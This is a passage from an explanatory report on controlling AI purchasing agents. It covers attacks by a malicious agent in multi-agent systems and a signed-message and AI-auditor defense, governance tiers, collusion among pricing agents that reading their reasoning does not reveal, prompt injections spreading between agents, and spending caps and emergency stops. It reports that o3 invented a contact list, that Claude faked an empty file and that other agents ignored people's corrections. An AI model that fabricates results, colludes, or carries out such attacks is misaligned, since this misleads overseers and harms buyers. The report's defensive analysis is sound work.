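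Researchers tried 13 attacks on 20 tasks, five times each. In each trial, one randomly chosen agent was malicious. With OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached the malicious agent about 70% of the time. When it did, returning a false answer or rewriting the task always ruined the result, while a false intermediate result ruined it 46% of the time. Other attacks made the agents read up to 7.7 times as much text or extracted up to 94% of the relevant past tasks stored in another agent's memory.

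The defense links the agents' signed messages in a hash chain. Each message contains the user's deadline and list of permitted agents. The next agent checks the whole chain before it continues. This takes negligible time compared with the models' work, which averages about 45 seconds per task. After the task, an AI auditor reads a summary of each step and names the agent it considers malicious.

| Attack | Caught by | Malicious agent among those blamed | Agents blamed |
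|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the task, altering finished work, padding the task or claiming to be the coordinator | Signatures and hashes | 100% | 2 |
| Returning a false answer | AI auditor | 100% | 1 |
| Telling another agent to return a false answer | AI auditor | 99% | 1 |
| Passing on a false intermediate result | AI auditor | 83% | 1 |
| Always choosing the least capable agent | AI auditor | 92% | 1 |
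| Sending the task around in a loop | AI auditor | 100% | 1 |
| Trying to extract private information (four attacks) | AI auditor | 100% | 1 |

Signature checks detected the four attacks that changed something another party had already signed. They couldn't show which agent was lying, because either the sender might have damaged the message or the receiver might have falsely accused the sender. Over many tasks, the malicious agent would keep appearing in these disputes while its partners changed. An agent that signs two different versions of the same step is easier to identify, because the two signatures prove it cheated.

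In the other nine attacks, the malicious agent followed the protocol and signed everything correctly. The auditor did worst on false intermediate results, probably because they can look like honest work. An agent that passes on the wrong product code in the stockroom would be a similar case.

Despite its 98% average across all attacks, the auditor is better suited to investigating after something has gone wrong than to routine monitoring. Laws and colleagues told it that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one even if none stood out, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. At about 3.3 seconds per audit, the auditor could read the records of 5,000 orders in under five hours, but with the same instructions it would accuse an agent in every one.

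Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. On seven of the attacks, the right agent was identified 64% of the time with a prompt adapted from earlier research on accidental failures, compared with 96% with the new prompt. The study didn't test colluding malicious agents, which could support each other's false results.

### Who can act

The firm could immediately start requiring signed messages from its own sub-agents, but it can't require them from a stranger's agent. Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers according to the rules all participants share. The examples here come from the stockroom.

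| Tier | Example | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The firm's ten sub-agents | The firm | Keep one ledger, read all the logs and stop any agent |
| Federated governance | The firm and its suppliers in a marketplace with agreed rules | Each company for its own agents, and the marketplace or a joint body for the rest | Require shared identities, signed records and joint tests, and monitor the whole market |
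| Open environments | An unknown company's agent on the open web | Each company for its own agents; companies, standards bodies and governments for shared infrastructure | Treat strangers as untrusted, limit exposure to them and build ways to verify them |

A firm can move to another tier without noticing, for example when a supplier starts using an agent instead of a person to answer order emails. The firm's system then includes an agent it doesn't control. This classification helps a firm decide whom to ask for a control, but Reid and colleagues base it mainly on other people's studies and don't measure how common the failures are.

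Even in the first tier, people may be unable to follow what happens. Ten sub-agents form 45 pairs that could exchange messages, and the reason for an order may be spread across several of their logs. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review their actions. It can begin long before anything visibly fails. To detect it, they suggest tracking how long requests have been waiting for approval and how long reviewers spend on each decision. A firm can also ask reviewers to reconstruct a finished job from its logs, and measure how long this takes and what they miss.

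### Audits across companies

In the second tier, each company can usually read only its own logs. If gloves arrive late, the firm's log may show a deadline of Friday, and the supplier's log may show that the order met the deadline. Both logs can be accurate if the firm meant delivery by Friday and the supplier meant shipment. A shared data format doesn't fix this unless the companies also agree on what "deadline" means.

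To combine their records, the companies need identities that all of them can verify and a shared tamper-evident log in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. The defense that Laws and colleagues tested relies on similar arrangements, including a shared directory of keys and honest agents that hand over their records on request. Companies have to agree on such arrangements before a dispute arises, because once it has, one of them may have a reason to refuse.

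Sometimes even a complete record won't show who was at fault. The ten sub-agents that together overspent the daily limit all followed their instructions. Heng recommends naming an owner for every limit that several agents share. In the stockroom, that would be whoever runs the ledger. Reid and colleagues likewise advise companies to assign accountability to particular roles in advance.

Nobody can require any of this in an open environment, where even counting the participants is difficult. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people. If an auditor finds a hundred matching accounts of an event, they may all come from one person's agents.

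### Errors that agents copy

If one sub-agent labels the code for large gloves as "medium" in the shared catalogue, the other nine will order the wrong size. Their agreement may even make the entry look reliable.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then took the file as evidence that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

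Using models from different companies didn't prevent this, and it may not prevent other shared errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

To detect copied errors, the firm can record who created each shared entry and what evidence it came from. Ten orders that rely on the same unverified entry then count as only one piece of evidence. Software should also regularly compare shared entries with a source outside the group, such as the supplier's signed product list. These methods work within a single firm, but if the entry came from a public tool or website, the firm may see only its own copy.

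Malicious instructions can also spread from agent to agent. Researchers found 506 attempted prompt injections on Moltbook in 72 hours, though that figure doesn't show how many succeeded. If each piece of text kept a label recording its origin as agents passed it on, a firm could more easily find the source of malicious instructions and the other agents that read them.

### Agents that react to one another

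Suppose 200 firms' agents buy gloves from whichever supplier is cheaper. Supplier A charges $38 and Supplier B charges $40, so all 200 order from Supplier A. Supplier A runs short and raises its price to $42, so all 200 switch to Supplier B, which then runs short too. Each agent chooses the cheapest gloves available, but together they keep exhausting one supplier's stock while the other's goes unsold.

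Reid and colleagues describe a similar loop among agents that shop for insurance or energy. Their example illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it. Automated trading did, however, contribute to the stock-market crash of May 2010. A loop like this needs many agents to react to the same signal at the same time, so buyers with long-term contracts or different delivery needs would weaken it.

No single buyer's log would reveal the loop, and each supplier sees only its own surge in orders. A marketplace or payment network could detect it by counting how many agents switch suppliers within the same few minutes. It could then delay some orders to give suppliers time to restock. On the open web, there may be no company that sees enough orders to do this.

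### Higher prices without an agreement

Suppliers' pricing agents can also learn to avoid competing with one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested AI sellers that valued future profits. It compared their prices with a benchmark in which each seller does the best it can for itself in a single round:

| Number of AI sellers | Price above the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
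| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

If all of the firm's suppliers charged 22% too much, about $36,000 of its $200,000 in daily spending would be overpayment. The firm's own limits wouldn't reveal this, because a $38 box of gloves passes them whether the competitive price is $38 or $31.

The coordination is fragile. It almost disappeared with five sellers and failed when AI models competed with an older kind of pricing algorithm. In other simulations reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), small changes in the wording of instructions moved prices up or down, and sellers in an auction colluded much more when they could message each other. But the review found few studies of agents trading together in a live market. The best real-world evidence Reid and colleagues cite concerns older software. Margins at German petrol stations with only one or two competitors rose by about 36%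 after they adopted algorithmic pricing.

Reading agents' reasoning does not reliably detect collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 gave the most accurate accounts of their reasoning in markets with three sellers, but still charged more than the competitive benchmark. An honest explanation of a pricing decision may contain no plan to collude.

Monitoring prices is more promising, but high prices alone don't prove collusion, because the agents may have misjudged the market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that the test is whether sellers punish a rival that cuts its price enough to make the cut unprofitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used AI agents' written plans to rerun a market from a chosen point. The results suggested that the agents avoided price cuts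 partly because they expected such punishment.

A marketplace could look for sellers whose prices repeatedly move together, then run copies of their agents in a test market and lower one seller's price. If the other agents respond with cuts that make the first cut unprofitable, the marketplace has evidence that they are enforcing a high price. If they don't, they may be setting high prices by mistake, and better information about demand could bring prices down. The test requires access to every seller's agent. A marketplace can make that access a condition of joining, but the glove buyer can't demand it.

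## Limiting the loss when a check comes too late

Suppose a software update makes the firm's purchasing agent place 20 orders a second instead of one every 17 seconds. Each order costs $40 and goes to an approved supplier, and the firm has no rule against repeat orders yet. Somebody notices after 45 minutes. The same formula as for slower faults, order rate × order value × delay, gives a maximum loss of 20 × $40 × 2,700 seconds, or $2.16 million.

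The $200 order limit never triggers, because no single order exceeds it. The $250,000 daily limit stops the agent after 5 minutes and 12 seconds, if software enforces it before each order and the agent has spent nothing else that day. But the limit resets at midnight, and if nobody has fixed the fault by then, the agent spends another $250,000 just as quickly. The software should therefore keep the agent switched off until a person restarts it.

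The formula includes only the price of the orders. The firm may recover part of that by returning goods. It may also lose more, for example if a stockroom has to close because the right gloves never came. An email that reveals what the firm pays its suppliers also does damage, though it has no order value.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers have used software that trades faster than people can follow for decades, and one of them had almost exactly this failure. Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the broker lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012:

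1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on the servers that sent orders to the market. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
2. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-off switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
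3. When the market opened on August 1, customer orders turned on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept buying and selling after the customers' orders were complete.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

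Knight could have stopped much sooner. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its software sent staff 97 emails about the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw a large volume building up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

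The staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on Power Peg there too. The system stayed connected to the market throughout. If Knight had told its staff to disconnect first and investigate later, they could have stopped the losses without knowing the cause.

### Rules for automated trading

The SEC had adopted a rule against such failures in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to a market, and it requires them to:

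- block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset limit on total credit or capital;
- block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones;
- review these controls at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify them.

Knight's compliance department had decided that the firm met the rule. It had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't asked what would happen if the order router itself went wrong. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed only that particular mistake. According to the SEC, Knight paid a $12 million penalty for breaking the rule, less than 3% of what it had already lost.

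The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 is more specific. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. They must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their open orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds.

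It is hard to say how many losses such rules have prevented. Knight's case shows only what happens without the controls, and successes mostly go uncounted because a broker whose limit stops a faulty program after one second has little to report.

### Trading halts

An exchange can also stop trading for everyone, and the crash of May 6, 2010 provides some direct evidence about this. US share prices fell sharply that day and recovered within minutes. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the findings of the two US market regulators, who concluded that one large sale set off the crash, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. A trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders quickly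 resold what they had bought, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The pause came exactly when the price hit its low for the day (IFM, 2011). Afterwards, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover, even though the program went on selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore seems to have worked by giving buyers time to think, without anyone finding or fixing the cause. But this is one event, and the price might have turned then anyway.

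Other automatic stops did harm on the same day. Many trading firms' programs paused when prices moved too far. When these firms withdrew at the same time, some shares had almost no buyers left and traded at absurd prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Halts were less successful on August 24, 2015, when automatic rules stopped trading 1,278 times. Of these halts, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose value depends on the shares they hold. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that many of the underlying shares weren't trading, and that fund prices fell rapidly. One adviser's orders to sell if prices fell 15% went through at losses of 30%. The halts were also a response to the disorder, so they may not have caused it, but they clearly didn't end it quickly.

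### How agent commerce differs

The firm's agent buys from hundreds of suppliers without going through an exchange. In this setting, which Reid and colleagues call an open environment, nobody can make every glove buyer pause for five seconds. The closest substitute is a payment network, which can refuse payments but can't detect orders the firm pays for another way.

A share order also has few parts, and software can compare its price with the last trade. An agent can take many more kinds of action, such as accepting a supplier's new contract terms by email, and no market price shows whether those terms are bad.

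Unlike brokers, small businesses such as a dentist's office that lets an agent order supplies don't have compliance departments or chief executives who sign certificates. They will therefore mostly have whatever limits their agent's provider or payment company sets by default.

Mistaken purchases are also harder to undo than mistaken share trades. Knight lost only about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, because somebody will nearly always buy shares at some price. The firm that ordered the gloves can't resell 54,000 orders as easily.

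### Caps and rate limits

The firm can reduce any of the three numbers in the formula. The table shows how different controls would affect the loss from the fault that places 20 orders a second at $40 each, assuming it starts at the beginning of a day.

| Control | What happens | Loss in 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No more than $200 per order | Never triggers | $2,160,000 |
| No more than $250,000 per day | Stops the agent after 5 minutes and 12 seconds | $250,000 |
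| No more than $20,000 per hour | Stops the agent after 25 seconds | $20,000 |
| No more than 10 orders a minute | Slows the agent but doesn't stop it | $18,000 |
| Automatic stop after 20 orders in a minute | Stops the agent after 1 second | $800 |

The agent normally places three or four orders a minute, so even the strictest of these controls leaves plenty of room for ordinary work. Limits on speed are a simple way to protect against fast faults. They need to be in software that the agent can't change, and they need to count orders from all copies of the agent together.

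None of these controls would catch a slow fault. If the agent orders the wrong gloves at its usual pace, it spends $200,000 a day without exceeding any limit. A separate cap of $2,000 a day for gloves would stop it after 50 orders, which takes a little over 14 minutes. The firm would need such a cap for every kind of product and would have to raise some of them before a busy season.

A thief who knows the threshold can also stay below it. At 19 orders a minute and $200 an order, the thief reaches the daily limit in 66 minutes.

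### Holding the money in escrow

Delaying payment to the seller also limits the loss. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, so a check that comes hours after the order can still save the money.

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, describe how this could work for agents that pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. A company called the operator runs the process:

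1. The supplier makes a signed offer with the price, the last time it may commit the goods, the time the hold expires, and the refund terms.
2. The firm's agent signs a payment for that exact offer, and the money moves into a program on a blockchain.
3. The supplier's order system reports that it has shipped the gloves.
4. The operator releases the money to the supplier. If the supplier hasn't shipped, the operator can cancel the hold instead.
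5. If the hold expires first, the firm can take the money back without anyone's permission.
6. For a set period after the supplier receives the money, the operator can still refund all or part of it.

The deadlines have to leave a gap. Otherwise, the supplier could ship the gloves at the last moment and the firm could take the money back before the payment went through. Mohammadkhani and colleagues compute the gap as

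M = Tₛ + Tᵢ + T_f + δ

where Tₛ is the time the operator needs to send the payment instruction, Tᵢ the time until a block includes it, T_f the time until that block is final, and δ the possible difference between clocks. If these are 60, 30, 10 and 20 seconds, the gap is two minutes. For a hold that expires at 6:00 p.m., the supplier may not commit the goods after 5:58.

If the faulty agent had paid this way and no supplier had shipped yet, the operator could cancel all 54,000 holds and the firm would lose little or nothing. But the firm has to trust the operator, which decides when to release the money. The supplier's system could also report a shipment that never happened, and the signed report would only show who made the claim.

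Refunds are another weak point, because a supplier may have spent the money by the time the firm asks for it back. The design allows the operator to delay payouts, keep part of each payment in reserve and cap the amount a supplier might have to refund. All three authors work for XDC AI, which would be the operator in the first deployment. They have not measured how the system performs.

For some purchases, software might confirm the delivery. The first version of AP2 allowed money to be held in escrow until "delivery confirmation" but didn't define what counted as confirmation. *VCAP-AP2 Binding* (Stone, 2026), a draft that has since expired, proposed having an independent verifier check the delivery before the system paid the seller or refunded the buyer. If the verifier didn't answer, the money would stay on hold while a person investigated. In Stone's example, the verifier opens a web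 page and looks for the words "Project completed", which a dishonest seller could put there. A web page also couldn't show the size of a glove in a box.

Some agents already use escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which a client pays into escrow and the provider later gets the money minus fees. Every job goes through the same program, so a flaw in it could affect them all.

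Escrow also ties up money. If suppliers took five days to deliver, about $1 million of the firm's payments would be on hold at any time. Small suppliers that need the money to buy stock might charge more or refuse escrow.

### Cards, x402 and finality

Card payments already have delays built in. The bank reserves the money, the supplier collects it later, and the buyer can dispute the charge after that. Visa handled more than 106 million disputes in 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). But disputes suit occasional mistakes better than mass ones. Disputing the 54,000 faulty orders at five minutes each would take the firm 4,500 hours. It could also lose many disputes, since its own agent placed the orders and the suppliers delivered what the agent asked for.

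x402 is a protocol that lets software pay in stablecoins for data, tools or computing. When an agent requests a paid resource, the server answers with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment, and a company called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain. This usually takes seconds. In x402's basic scheme, neither the buyer nor the facilitator can then reverse the payment, so the buyer gets the money back only if the seller sends a new payment.

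*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) points out that a blockchain can still drop a recent block and the payment in it, so a seller that hands over data too early may end up unpaid. A buyer may also pay for work that was never done, because facilitators submit payments without checking that the seller did the work (*A402*, 2026).

The amounts are still small. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers cut the total by about half, to $25.6 million. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that looked like the work of AI agents, because ordinary scripts leave the same traces.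 Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments, so the result depends heavily on what the analyst leaves out. Hodge estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, roughly what the stockroom agent spends in an hour.

Small payments can add up to a large loss. An agent stuck in a loop that buys data 20 times a second at 26 cents would spend about $14,000 in 45 minutes, and no single payment would look unusual. Hodge warns that controls designed for human payments miss this pattern, and that x402 has no natural place for a hold or a review. TRM Labs sells monitoring, so it has an interest in giving this warning. The simplest protection is to keep little money in the agent's wallet, which requires no monitoring. If the wallet contains $100, the agent can't lose more than $100 from it. The firm using the agent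 then has to refill the wallet more often, and any automatic refills need a limit too.

### An emergency stop that works

A cap acts on its own. An emergency stop is for faults that no cap anticipates, such as an agent that starts sending suppliers strange emails. To stop the stockroom agent completely, the firm would have to:

1. block new actions at the gateway;
2. cancel the agent's payment credentials with the companies that issued them, in case it can get around the gateway;
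3. stop every sub-agent;
4. cancel orders that suppliers haven't shipped, and any payments still on hold;
5. save the logs before anyone tries a repair.

The first step takes a moment, but the others depend on outside companies and can take much longer. Suppliers that keep old copies of a cancelled key may accept it for up to a day. The firm should therefore practice the whole procedure and measure how long it takes, because the loss formula uses that time. If the procedure takes ten minutes and the agent is placing 20 orders a second, the firm loses another $480,000 unless the first step works.

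An emergency stop can't depend on the agent working correctly, since the agent may be what is broken. The person on duty also needs permission to use the stop without first proving what is wrong. At Knight Capital, people watched the positions grow while technicians looked for the cause.

### False alarms and deliberate ones

Stopping the agent also has drawbacks. A six-hour halt would delay 1,250 of the firm's orders, nearly all of them good. Stopping it halfway through a job can also cause errors. For example, if the supplier has shipped an order of gloves that the agent hasn't recorded, the agent may order the same gloves again when it restarts.

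How often a stop triggers falsely depends on the threshold. If the agent's normal orders arrive at random, it will place more than 10 in a minute once or twice a day, so a stop set at 10 would interrupt legitimate orders that often. It would place more than 20 in a minute less than once in a thousand years. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 would remove nearly all the false alarms, and a fault that places 20 orders a second would cost only $400 more. Real orders come in bursts, for example after a delivery updates many stock records at once, so the firm should check its own busiest minutes before choosing a threshold.

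An attacker can also set off a stop on purpose. Someone who can feed the agent false stock counts could make it place 21 orders in a minute and shut down the firm's purchasing. If the only limit is a daily one, the attacker could use it up early in the morning, and the agent couldn't buy anything for the rest of the day. If many firms' agents stop buying whenever a price jumps by 20%, a false price could halt them all at once, much as the trading firms withdrew in 2010.

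Narrower stops do less damage. The firm could pause one product or one supplier first, slow the agent down when it reaches 10 orders a minute, and stop it completely only at 20. That requires someone on call who can restart it quickly, even at night.

### What financial regulators have said

British regulators have said the most about these risks. In December 2025, Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told Reuters that the new risks of agents come mainly from "the ability for something to be done at pace". NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were then preparing trials of agents with retail customers, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for an analysis of the risks from agentic AI in March 2026. The FCA and the Treasury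 are also considering whether payment rules have to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed the subject on June 29 at a European Central Bank conference (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes her as saying that the biggest issues include how to settle disputes, how to assign liability, and consent, especially when one approval covers many transactions. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* adds fraud to her list. A few days earlier, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi had said that traditional rule-making alone wouldn't keep pace with the technology.

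In July, the FCA published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. Two of its seven recommendations are to "enable the foundations for agentic finance" and to monitor the move toward autonomous models and adapt the rules. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will spend three to six months reviewing which activities it should regulate. Senior managers' existing duties and the duty to treat consumers well will not change, and examples of good and poor practice are due later in the year.

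These statements are mainly about who consents and who pays. Britain does not yet appear to have a rule requiring software to enforce limits before a shopping agent's order goes out, like the SEC's rule for brokers. If regulators want one, they will have to decide who must install the limits. A small business can't build a gateway, and its payment provider can cap spending but may never see what the agent bought.
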